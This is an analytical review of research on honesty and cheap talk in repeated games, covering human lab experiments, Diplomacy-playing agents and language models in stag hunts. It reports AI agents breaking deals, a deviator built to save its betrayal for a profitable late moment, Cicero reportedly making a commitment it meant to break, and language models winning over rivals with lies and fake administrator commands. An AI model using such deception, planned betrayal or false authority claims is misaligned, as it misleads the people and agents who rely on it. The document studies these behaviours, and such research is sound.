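They draw the same lesson for government: a minister who wants full information from a bureaucrat has to accommodate some of the bureaucrat's wishes.

### What the players must be able to see

The proofs assume that after every round each player sees the other's whole strategy, including what Clara would have said about a different car and how likely Hugo would have been to buy it. Kivinen and Kuzmics call this assumption extremely strong, but they show that the main theorem still holds if the players see only the actual state, the message and the action. They conjecture that compromises like Hugo's also survive this change in every such game. They argue that the compromises in the two examples above survive because a player can follow a fixed rotation instead of randomizing,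 and the other player can check it. For instance, Hugo might buy every third car that Clara calls bad.

Even then, the truth has to come out after every round, and each new state has to be independent of the earlier ones. The results don't cover a patient who never learns whether an operation was necessary.

The test is also easy to pass. An equilibrium in which the pair babble forever is renegotiation-proof by this definition, because it contains nothing better for them to move to. So the theory describes compromises that would last, but it doesn't imply that two people will find one.

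### Paying for honesty in the laboratory

Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested how people respond to an adviser who can lie. In each round, a computer picked left or right with equal probability. A recommender saw the direction and told a decision-maker to go left or right, truthfully or not. The decision-maker then chose left, middle or right. The recommender earned $3 for left, $1 for middle and nothing for right, whatever the true direction. The decision-maker earned $3 for matching the direction, $2 for middle and nothing for going the wrong way.

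After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. Each person played 20 such series of rounds, called cycles, with a new partner in each. The decision-maker learned the true direction after every round.

Without trust, the decision-maker always picks the middle, which pays him $2 a round and the recommender $1. If he always follows honest advice, he earns $3 a round and she averages $1.50. But when the direction is right rather than left, she can gain $3 by lying. If he responds by picking the middle for the rest of the cycle, she loses $0.50 a round over an expected three more rounds, or $1.50 in total, which is less than she gained from the lie.

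He can change this by picking the middle whenever she says "right". Honesty then earns her an average of $2 a round. A lie gains her $2 but costs her $1 a round, which adds up to $3, so she does better to tell the truth. He earns $2.50 a round, which is less than if she were honest without this incentive but more than if she weren't honest at all. *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* calls what he gives up an "information rent".

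Few pairs settled on this arrangement by themselves. *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019) gives detailed results for the basic game and several variations. The figures below are for the last eight cycles.

| | Recommender told the truth when the direction was right | Decision-maker went left when told "left" | Decision-maker went left when left was correct |
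|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic game** | 26% | 25% | 28% |
| **Decision-maker also sees what the message would have been for the other direction** | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| **Decision-maker can pay the recommender directly** | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| **Players chat before each cycle** | 80% | 83% | 86% |

In the basic game, most people behaved as if talk were useless. Recommenders with a lasting partner were only slightly more honest than those who changed partners every round, and across all rounds the difference was not statistically significant. Wilson and Vespa note that people in one-shot experiments tend to be more honest than theory predicts, which makes so little honesty surprising in a repeated game that can support it.

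Partners who stayed together did react to each other. Wilson and Vespa estimate that decision-makers in the last eight cycles were about 21 percentage points more likely to follow a "left" recommendation if the previous message had been true. Recommenders were about 21 points less likely to lie about a "right" direction if the decision-maker had rewarded their last message by going left when told "left" or picking the middle when told "right".

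The trouble was that the two sides wanted different bargains. Wilson and Vespa estimate that 24% of recommenders would be honest as long as they received the rent, but only 8% of decision-makers followed a strategy of paying it. Another 14% of decision-makers tried to use honest advice without paying.

Letting decision-makers see the recommender's whole strategy, which is close to what Kivinen and Kuzmics assume, had no statistically reliable effect. It let a recommender prove in the first round that she meant to be honest whichever direction came up, but it didn't settle how to divide the gains.

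Chat made players more honest and more trusting. Players in the chat version could discuss strategy freely before each of the last eight cycles. During the first 12 cycles, before any chat, they had behaved like players in the basic game. Once they could talk, decision-makers picked the middle 73% of the time when told "right", compared with 39% in the basic game. The comparison is imperfect because in the last five cycles of the basic game, players had to choose their moves before learning the previous round's outcome. Still, players were more honest and more trusting in all three chat sessions than in any session of the other versions.

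Two people independently read 180 of the conversations. Of the chats they agreed on, 77% mentioned exchanging honesty for the middle choice, and 7% mentioned honesty with nothing in return. Pairs who mentioned the exchange were about 50 percentage points more likely to go left every time left was correct. This correlation may not be causal, since pairs already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to propose the exchange.

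Some pairs agreed on a different payment. When told "right", the decision-maker would alternate between right and left, so that the recommender earned $3 every other time. Each player then averages $2.25 a round. As in Hugo's concession, the receiver sometimes uses the information and sometimes does what the sender would like best. Another recommender proposed to cheat just once if the cycle lasted five rounds, and her partner accepted.

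These results fit the idea that recommenders must earn a rent to stay honest, but they don't test Kivinen and Kuzmics's reason for it. With a 75% chance of another round, the recommender needs the rent even if the decision-maker is certain to carry out his threat of permanent distrust. Without the rent, that threat would deter lies only if the chance of another round were at least 6/7, or about 86%. Players also chatted only before a cycle began, so they couldn't negotiate a fresh start after a lie. Only about 7% of the chats that mentioned the exchange spelled out a punishment, usually picking the middle from then on, which both players would have had reason to call off.

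That punishment isn't necessary if the players are patient enough. Under Kivinen and Kuzmics's conditions, a decision-maker who has been lied to could, for a while, go right when told "right" and pick the middle when told "left". He would still average $2.50 as long as the recommender told the truth, and she could earn at most $1 a round whatever she said.

Two further versions of the experiment show that people can sometimes get honest advice without paying for it. Wilson and Vespa changed the payoffs so that mutual distrust was as harsh a punishment as either player could impose. Recommenders then told the truth about an unfavorable direction 61% of the time in one version and 52% in the other. An estimated 58% and 40% of decision-makers took full advantage of honest advice and stopped trusting after a lie, which was the most common strategy. These players could not chat, so once a decision-maker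 stopped trusting, the pair had no easy way to ask for or offer forgiveness.

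## Negotiating agents in the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, two players can both gain from an honest deal, but unlike Clara and Hugo, they can do so only by taking from the other five players. In the end, all seven compete for the same prize.

Each player commands armies and fleets on a map of Europe before the First World War. A player needs 18 of the map's 34 supply centers to win. Each turn, players negotiate, often in private, and then all reveal their orders at the same time. Nothing they say is binding, so their promises are cheap talk.

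Players need each other because all units are equally strong. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of two rival units, in Burgundy and Gascony, that both try to enter Paris. Neither succeeds alone, but the unit from Burgundy gets in if a unit in Picardy supports it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, so a player can gain a province when someone else keeps a promise of support.

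If the seven players are equally good, each starts with about a 14.3% chance of winning. Suppose Red and Green make a deal that raises their chances to 17% each. The other five then share 66% instead of 71.4%, or about 13.2% each. The deal is positive-sum for Red and Green but zero-sum across all seven players. Their joint gain is also temporary, because if they eliminate everyone else, the game between them becomes zero-sum and they have no more reason to believe each other than Ann and Ben had.

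Players who negotiate more tend to gain territory. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from online games between people. All eight kinds of message they looked for, from discussing moves to giving compliments, were more common among players who gained supply centers that game year. The correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24) and don't show that talking caused the gains. For example, apologies were also correlated with gaining centers, perhaps because players apologized for taking them.

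### Two ways to make a deal

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied deals between computer players. They started with agents that could play well but not communicate. The agents used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate each player's chance of winning. Both networks were trained first on human games and then through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The researchers then kept the networks fixed and let the agents negotiate by exchanging formal contracts about the next turn rather than sentences.

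Under the first set of rules, called Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract is peace. Neither side may attack a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. An agent simulates the next turn many times, with and without peace, and proposes peace if that gives it a higher chance of winning. Two agents have a deal if both propose peace. An agent can be at peace with several others at once.

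Under the second set of rules, Propose-Choose, a contract lists every order that both sides will give. Each agent can offer one contract to each of the others. It then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both sides choose it. If an offer favors its proposer too much, the other agent is likely to choose a contract with someone else.

The agents use the Nash bargaining solution to find offers that both sides might accept. It picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. For example, the agents prefer a deal that adds two percentage points to both Red's and Green's chances of winning (a product of 4) to one that adds three points to Red's and one to Green's (a product of 3). They measure gains against what each side could expect without the deal, including what it might gain from a deal with another player.

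At first, the agents had to keep their contracts. Kramár and colleagues mixed one to six negotiators with silent agents that used the same networks, and ran 10,000 games for each mix. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents under Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators they could make deals with.

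These ratios make the benefit to each negotiator look larger than it is. If the ratio of 2.49 came from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, as the trend suggests, and every game had one winner, then each negotiator won about 15.6% of the games, only slightly more than an even share. The silent agent won about 6.3%. Much of the advantage of being able to make deals therefore comes from not being the only player who is excluded from them.

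### Agents that break their deals

Kramár and colleagues next allowed agents to break contracts. The original negotiators, called Baseline Negotiators, still treated every contract as binding. They keep their own contracts and trust their partners to do the same, so they continue making deals with a partner that has broken every previous one.

Two kinds of defector played against the Baseline Negotiators. One of them, the Simple Deviator, agrees to deals in the same way as a Baseline Negotiator, then picks its moves as if it had never agreed to anything. It won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, even though it didn't use its knowledge of what its partner had promised to do.

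A Conditional Deviator does use that knowledge. It assumes that its partner will keep the deal, then compares its own best move that breaks the deal with its best move that keeps it. It breaks the deal if doing so gives it a higher estimated chance of winning, however small the difference. It won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators. If it won three times as often, a lone deviator playing six honest opponents would win a third of all games, and each opponent would win a ninth.

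### Shunning and punishment

The researchers then gave the honest agents two ways to respond to broken contracts. If an agent breaks a contract with a Binary Negotiator, the Binary Negotiator makes no more deals with that agent for the rest of the game.

A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the deviator lose. It maximizes its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one move would leave it with a 20% chance and the deviator with 15%, and another would leave them with 18% and 10%. A Baseline Negotiator, which maximizes only its own chance, would choose the first move, but a Sanctioning Agent chooses the second because the difference is eight points rather than five.

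In the table, "wins" compares the average win rate of one agent of the first type with that of one agent of the second type.

| First type | Second type | Wins of the first compared with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators | Silent agents | Up to 1.56 times as many (Mutual Proposal) or 2.49 times (Propose-Choose) |
| Simple Deviators | Baseline Negotiators | Significantly more |
| Conditional Deviators | Baseline Negotiators | Two to three times as many |
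| Conditional Deviators | Binary Negotiators | Sometimes more, when Binary Negotiators are few, but by a much smaller margin |
| Conditional Deviators | Sanctioning Agents | Far fewer when Sanctioning Agents are the majority |

Shunning helps less than punishment, probably because the deviator loses only its future deals with the victim. The deviator keeps what it gained by breaking the deal, and the victim loses a partner too. Each agent also responds only when someone breaks a contract with it, so a deviator can cheat each of its six opponents once before it runs out of partners. If players heard about each other's broken deals, they could refuse to deal with the deviator sooner.

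However, punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher. In the example above, the Sanctioning Agent lowers its own chance of winning by two percentage points to lower the deviator's by five. Since the chances of all seven players add up to 100%, the other five players gain those seven points between them without doing anything. An agent that cared only about winning would rather let another player punish the deviator.

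Hugo's threat never to believe Clara again had a similar weakness. Sanctioning Agents carry out their threat because the researchers designed them to. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of such agents is only close to an equilibrium. If agents could keep learning, some might stop punishing when it hurt their own results, and others might start breaking deals themselves. Punishing also hurts the punisher more as deviators become more common, so the defense is weakest in the populations that most need it.

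When every agent keeps its deals, Sanctioning Agents play exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so their willingness to punish neither helps nor hurts them. A population could therefore lose that willingness without anyone noticing until a deviator arrived.

### Waiting for the right moment

A Conditional Deviator provokes its opponents early in the game, often for a tiny gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every deal until breaking one looks especially profitable and safe. From then on, it plays like a Conditional Deviator.

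The deviator decides whether to break a deal based on how much doing so would immediately raise its chance of winning and how much retaliation could hurt it. It estimates the harm from retaliation as the smaller of two numbers: its strongest deal partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all the players outside that pair. The estimate is low when the partner is too weak to do much harm, and also when the partner is the only serious rival left, because that partner would soon attack anyway. For example, if the deviator has a 50% chance of winning, its strongest partner 45% and everyone else 5%, the estimate is 5%.

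The researchers tried different thresholds for the two numbers in games against six Sanctioning Agents. With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator won 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. The first difference is about a quarter of a percentage point (14.5% of games compared with 14.25%). Each setting had somewhat more than 40,000 games, and by a rough calculation chance could easily shift the ratio by 1% or 2%, so the real advantage may be even smaller.

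The Learned Deviator gained this advantage while keeping 99.8% of its deals under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. In the few Mutual Proposal games where it broke a deal, it first did so on turn 82 on average, and the games lasted an average of 101 turns. It won about 53% of them. It betrayed others only when its position was already favorable, so these wins don't show that betrayal raised its chances from 14% to 53%.

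Kramár and colleagues point out that people who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. The senders in Paris who saved their first lie for the fifth round had a similar plan. Sanctioning Agents don't anticipate such a betrayal, but this hardly matters because the threat of punishment leaves so few opportunities to profit from one.

These agents had an easier task than people do. A contract states exactly which orders it allows, and everyone sees the orders afterwards, so nobody can break a deal by accident or argue about what it meant. The Learned Deviator was also fairly crude. It considered only two numbers, and after breaking one deal it stopped being careful about the rest. A deviator with more freedom to choose when to break deals might do better.

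Neither kind of defensive agent ever forgives a betrayal, so trust is never restored in these games. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing several games with the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate, because a betrayal on turn 82 would then also put cooperation in later games at risk.

### Cicero and the limits of honest messages

Also in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy with people and negotiated in English. It combined a language model with a planning system that chose its moves. Meta's researchers designed it to base its messages on the moves it was planning for the current turn, so that it would not announce one move while planning another.

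Cicero could still mislead other players under this constraint, either by changing its plan after sending a message or by keeping quiet about an attack. The constraint applied to planned moves, so it didn't guarantee that Cicero's other statements were true.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, argues that Cicero deceived people. According to the survey, Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep in a game it won as France, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Elsewhere, Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia, and it once claimed to have a girlfriend.

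The three examples are not equally damaging to Meta's claim. If Cicero meant to keep its agreement with Russia at the time, its message was honest, although the attack broke the commitment. Its claim about a girlfriend was false, but wasn't about a move. Only the commitment in the French game, if the survey's interpretation is correct, was the kind of lie the constraint should have prevented. The survey's examples were chosen to show that deception happened, so they don't indicate how often it did.

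A later experiment suggests another explanation, that Cicero's messages often had little to do with its plans. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), two to four people played in each of 24 games and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. Cicero won 20 games, but people filled only 69 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally strong. The result is good evidence that Cicero played better than its human opponents, though not as strong as 20 wins in 24 games would suggest.

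According to ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, preventing Cicero from sending messages, or limiting it to very basic ones, did not significantly change its score. Jonathan May, a researcher, said of its messages, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." If he is right, Cicero's victories are weak evidence about whether honesty helps a player win at Diplomacy, because Cicero would have won most of them without sending messages.

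### Language models that make promises

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave them a written description of the board, let them exchange messages, and tracked how often four of them kept their promises. The tested model always played France. It negotiated for up to three rounds before each set of orders, and games ended by the in-game year 1925.

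One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2% on average, and Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. The table shows the share of broken promises by type. Defense means a non-aggression pact, and neutrality means not interfering with another player.

| | Defense | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
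|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| **Qwen3** | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| **Mistral-Small** | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four usually kept promises to leave others alone and usually broke promises to help them. Kimi-K2 had a worse record than Gemini mainly because it attacked or interfered more often after promising not to. It also promised joint attacks nearly twice as often, but if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

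Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and support orders are difficult for language models. In their main benchmark, between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. A model that promised support and then wrote the order incorrectly would look like a defector.

The evidence is also limited, since it comes from 32 games, eight per model. Three judges agreed only moderately on a sample of 50 messages, even though all three were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness. The four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

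Kimi-K2 broke many more promises than Gemini-2.5-Flash, the most reliable model, but gained no clear advantage in score. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 preprint by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, lists scores from a separate set of 20 games per model. Each score adds up the years a model survived, its supply centers at the end and a bonus for winning early. Kimi-K2 scored 40.6 ± 3.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 39.5 ± 2.7. These margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate advantage for Kimi-K2.

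All six opponents in those games were copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model. Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that the value of breaking a promise depends heavily on how opponents react. But the promise data cover only France's actions, so they can't show whether its opponents stopped trusting it or tried to punish it.

Good relationships may also lower a player's score. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 41.2, and stayed on better terms with its opponents than Kimi-K2 did. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when neither could send messages, but by only 0.65 when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would be a disadvantage in a game where a player can win only if others lose territory. But only the gap without messages was statistically significant, and they did not test whether the two gaps differed. They also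 did not measure whether o3 kept its promises.

Most models rated their relationships as neutral at the start, but the ratings fell steeply as a model gained supply centers, even without broken promises. A stronger partner is more useful in a deal but is also closer to winning.

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether a player could win back its enemies. They set up a position in which all six other players, controlled by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. They then told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy, but lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Fake administrator commands succeeded 31% of the time. Any improvement on "enemy" counted as success. Each trial covered one round of talks and no later play, so it is unknown whether the other players could have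 relied on Turkey afterwards.

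## Language models in a stag hunt with a false signaller

In Diplomacy a broken promise can pay, because all seven players compete for one prize. In a stag hunt everyone prefers the same outcome, so a liar has much less to gain. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, put a liar into a stag hunt anyway and recorded how long groups of language models went on believing it. (In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way at all, including maliciously.)

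Four players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10. A player who hunts hare always earns 3, and a player who hunts stag earns nothing if anyone else hunts hare. Before choosing, each player broadcasts a single non-binding word. A game lasts five rounds.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had used the same payoffs with four models, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The models' cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% with one-word messages. None of the models was instructed to lie.

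### How much trust stag requires

If *p* is the chance that all three other players hunt stag, stag earns 10*p* on average and hare earns 3, so stag is worth playing only if *p* is at least 0.3. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) gives the general rule for games of this kind. The minimum probability is the loss from a failed risky choice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a successful one, both measured against the safe choice. Here the loss is 3 and the gain is 7, which gives 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3.

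This threshold is lower than the 7/8 that Calliope needed, but *p* is the probability that three players all hunt stag. If each does so independently with the same probability, that probability has to be at least 0.67, since 0.67 cubed is about 0.3. If one player is certain to hunt hare, *p* is zero however reliable the other two are.

But the other players have good reason to believe the first promise. Aumann's objection doesn't apply here, because hare earns 3 whatever the others do, so a player who plans to choose it gains nothing by misleading them. People in the Manchester experiment nearly always kept such promises when the safe choice paid a fixed amount.

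### After the first lie

El Mir and colleagues used the same four models as the earlier study. In each game, a simple program replaced one of them, chosen at random. The program always said "stag" and always hunted hare. Other versions had two such programs, or one that always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining models chose stag, over 20 games per version.

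| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liar** | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| **One liar** | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| **Two liars** | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| **One half-time liar** | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

A single betrayal cut stag choices from 98% to 43%. The half-time liar kept its word in the first round of about half the games, so the slower fall it caused doesn't mean the models were more forgiving. If they had reacted to a kept promise as they did without a liar (91%) and to a broken one as they did with a permanent liar (43%), stag choices in round two would have averaged 67%, close to the 62% observed.

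El Mir and colleagues write that about half the models kept cooperating after they detected the lie. The 50% figure is an average over all five rounds, including the first, when there was nothing to detect. Over the last four rounds, the average was 38%.

That average also combines two very different responses. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 per round with one permanent liar in the group, while Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. Stag always earns 0 in these games and hare always earns 3, so we can calculate the models' choices from their earnings. A conditional believer stops trusting after the first lie, so it hunts stag once and then hare four times, earning 12 points in five rounds, or 2.4 per round. Mixtral and DeepSeek did almost exactly this. Qwen and Llama chose hare 15% of the time, so they kept trusting almost as much as a face-value receiver would.

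The models' written reasoning is consistent with this pattern. In the second round of one game, Mixtral identified the player that had said "stag" but hunted hare, predicted that it would do so again, and chose hare for the rest of the game. In the fifth round of another game, Qwen noted that one player had hunted hare every time, but suggested that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust and chose stag again.

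Trying stag a second time can be reasonable. If a successful attempt would restore cooperation for the remaining four rounds, each player would gain 28 points compared with hare, while a failed attempt would lose 3. The attempt is therefore worth making if its chance of success is at least 3/31, or about 10%. Another attempt is much harder to justify after four identical betrayals.

### Who gains when a model keeps trusting

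El Mir and colleagues describe the persistent models as exploited and call their low earnings an "alignment tax", a loss that well-behaved models take when they meet hostile ones. Yet each time Qwen hunts stag in a group with a permanent liar, it gives up 3 points and no other player gains any. The liar earns 3 whether Qwen hunts stag or hare, and so do Mixtral and DeepSeek once they have switched to hare. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a defector gains when its partner trusts it, and language models have also played games of that kind.

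Lying also hurts the liar, which could earn 10 points by keeping its word with three trusting partners. An agent that wanted points would therefore not behave this way, so the experiment is a better model of a broken or hostile participant than of a selfish one. Group cooperation fails completely because the rules require all four players to hunt stag and one never does, so this failure is not a finding about language models.

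The half-time liar earned 2.64 per round and the other players 2.37, a difference El Mir and colleagues report as an 11% premium. With margins of error of 0.80 and 0.73, the difference could easily be chance. The liar would have earned more, 3 per round, by hunting hare every time. All four players hunted stag together in 12% of rounds. Since the liar hunted stag in about half of all rounds, the others all joined it in about 24% of those, less than the 30% needed to make hunting stag worthwhile.

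The other three models could have done much better against the model that lied half the time. If all three had hunted stag in every round, the hunt would have succeeded in half the rounds and earned them an average of 5 per round, compared with 3 from hare. The liar was reliable enough at these payoffs, and the remaining obstacle was each honest player's worry that the other two had given up on stag.

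### How stable the two responses are

El Mir and colleagues say a model has switched permanently if it hunts hare in every round after the first betrayal. They call a model defection-prone if it switches permanently in more than half its games, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. To test whether these labels hold, they changed the members of the four-player groups, adding OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also ran groups of two to six players. The table shows the total number of games with one permanent liar in which each model switched permanently.

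| | Four players, different members | Two to six players |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixtral** | 45 of 45 | 68 of 68 |
| **DeepSeek** | 34 of 34 | 40 of 43 |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| **GPT-4o** | 27 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| **Qwen** | 11 of 44 | 0 of 70 |
| **Llama** | 3 of 13 | 2 of 62 |

Mixtral, DeepSeek and Llama each behaved much the same throughout, but GPT-4o counts as defection-prone in the first set of games and cooperation-persistent in the second. It is still listed as consistent in both of the paper's robustness tables, although its behavior is described in the accompanying text as mixed and possibly dependent on its partners. In the second set, GPT-4o played only in the groups of five and six, so either the size of the group or its members could explain the change.

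In 12 of its 27 games in the first set, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. Those games count as permanent switches, but they aren't evidence that a lie destroyed its trust. Qwen's label is also less certain than it looks, because in one mix of four models it switched in 7 of 15 games, and one more switch would have changed its label to defection-prone.

The two-player games are the clearest evidence that Qwen kept choosing stag for some reason other than loyalty to honest teammates. Its only partner was the false signaller, and in 11 games Qwen never gave up stag for good.

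El Mir and colleagues can't tell whether training, size or some other difference between the models causes the split. Five of the six models date from 2024, so the labels may not fit their successors.

### Knowing that something is hidden

Cooperation can also collapse when nobody lies. In another set of games, also without a liar, El Mir and colleagues limited whose words each model could see. In the ring, each player saw the words of its two neighbors but not those of the player opposite. In the star, the player at the center saw everyone's words, and the others saw only the center player's. The instructions described these limits to some groups but not to others.

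| | All four hunted stag, limits described | All four hunted stag, limits unmentioned | Stag choices, limits described | Stag choices, limits unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone's words visible** | 70% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| **Ring** | 5% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| **Star** | 0% | 80% | 24% | 88% |

The missing words themselves mattered little, since groups in the ring cooperated perfectly when they weren't told that any were missing. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that a model told about the limits starts to treat the unseen players' intentions as a risk.

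Such worry can be rational. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) explains that in a hunt that needs three people, a hunter wants to know both that the other two are willing and that each of them knows the other is willing, since either might stay home for fear that the other will. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) summarizes Michael Chwe's model of revolt, which involves the same difficulty. Each person will join only if enough others do, and learns only how many participants each neighbor requires. People then have to work out whether their neighbors' requirements will be met as well as their own.

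In the ring, no player knows what the player opposite said. If we number the players 1 to 4 in order, players 1 and 3 are opposite each other, as are players 2 and 4. Player 1 therefore has to guess what player 3 will do, and also whether players 2 and 4 will trust each other.

Rospuskova and colleagues prove that such doubts can rule out cooperation. In their model, a risky joint action succeeds only if conditions are favorable and all of a player's neighbors take part. Players honestly share what they know about the conditions with everyone within a certain distance. If they stand in an infinite line, each player sees one piece of evidence that the next player doesn't, however large that distance is. The resulting doubt spreads from neighbor to neighbor until every player chooses the safe action. On a two-dimensional grid, neighbors' views differ by many pieces of evidence, so the unseen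 evidence is predictable on average and cooperation can survive.

However, the result for the line holds only when the risky action requires high enough confidence, and 0.3 is a low requirement. If player 1 believes the words it sees and expects its neighbors to hunt stag, it should choose hare only when it thinks player 3 is at least 70% likely to choose hare. The models had hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round without a liar or any restriction, so the facts did not justify nearly that much suspicion.

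Mixtral and DeepSeek acted distrustfully from the start. When told about the limits of the ring, they chose stag only 7% and 8% of the time. Over 20 games of five rounds, that is about seven or eight stag choices each, so each model must have hunted hare throughout at least 12 games, declining to cooperate before any hunt could fail. Llama and Qwen still chose stag 67% and 59% of the time.

The two sets of instructions differed in other ways besides whether they mentioned the limits. The version that described the limits also prompted the models to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other version left out the number of players and removed unseen players' past actions from the record, so a model in the ring could have assumed that it had only two partners and could see everything they both said.

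This wording probably accounts for some of the difference. Even when every word was visible, all four players hunted stag in 70% of rounds with one set of instructions and 100% with the other. But groups that knew they could see everything cooperated far more than groups that knew they couldn't, so knowing about the limits probably mattered too. A fairer test would describe the limits neutrally and keep everything else the same.

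The uninformed groups cooperated perfectly, but none of them contained a liar, so their results don't show that hiding limits is safe. When El Mir and colleagues added a permanent liar to the star, the others chose stag 28% of the time if the liar was on the outside and 13% if it was at the center. Models that knew the limits had chosen stag 24% of the time in a star without a liar. An outside liar therefore did no visible further damage, but a liar at the center did, and its signals were the only ones the others could see.

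Warning models about liars can also make agreement harder when no liars are present. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a model to settle on one number, with no payoff depending on which number they chose. Qwen3-14B groups reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of runs when the instructions warned that malicious agents might be present, and in 75.4% when they did not. The instructions without the warning stated that all agents were honest and told the models to trust them, although Berdoz and colleagues describe this version as simply omitting the warning. The gap therefore measures the effect of a warning compared with a reassurance.

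A restricted view doesn't always prevent cooperation, even when the models can't talk. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen 2.5 model play a stag hunt that also required unanimity. Each copy saw its own history, an anonymous summary of the group's last result, and the past actions of the players it was allowed to observe. The groups settled on stag under almost every arrangement of who could observe whom. Larger Qwen models were among those that chose stag most persistently in El Mir and colleagues' games, so the result may reflect the tendencies of this model family more than the effect of a limited view.

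### When actions change along with reports

A stag hunt can succeed despite a defector if it doesn't require every player. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied hunts that succeed if enough players take part. In their main setting, five copies of the same model play, and at least three must hunt stag. Stag earns 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while hare always earns 2. A player should therefore hunt stag if the chance that at least two of the other four do so is one half or more. Even if one of the four always hunts hare, stag is worthwhile if each of the remaining three independently hunts it with probability at least one half.

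The players speak in turn, and each player's report is also its move. Liu and colleagues chose some players at random and reversed their decisions. If one of these players chose stag, the simulator changed the choice to hare, had the model write a new justification for hare, and showed this version to everyone who spoke later. The simulator also counted the choice as hare when determining whether the hunt succeeded. The other players didn't know that the simulator had changed anyone's choices.

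Hunts succeeded 97% of the time when one player in five had their choice reversed, but only 12% of the time when four in five did. If the players' original choices had counted, 78% of the hunts with four in five reversed would have had at least three stag hunters.

In this experiment, every report matched the move that determined payoffs, so the fall to 12% does not show that false messages made trust collapse. A player who read "hare" and expected the speaker to contribute nothing to the hunt was right. The report was false only about the speaker's original choice, which no longer affected anyone's payoff. El Mir and colleagues' liar, by contrast, said "stag" and then hunted hare, so believing it led to a mistake.

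The reversals can ruin a hunt even if all the players trust each other. Suppose all five choose stag. With two reversed, three stag hunters remain and the hunt succeeds. With three or four reversed, too few remain and it fails. When four are reversed, a hunt can succeed only if at least two of the reversed players originally chose hare, so the 12% of hunts that succeeded depended on some players not choosing stag. The success rate shows how errors in carrying out decisions affect a group. It can't measure trust, because it improves when players refuse to cooperate.

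The original choices are more informative about the models' behavior, and honest players chose stag less often as reversals became more common. But the 78% covers all five players, four of whom had their choices reversed, so it doesn't measure honest players' trust. As Liu and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show what would have happened without reversals, because players had already seen some of the altered reports when they chose.

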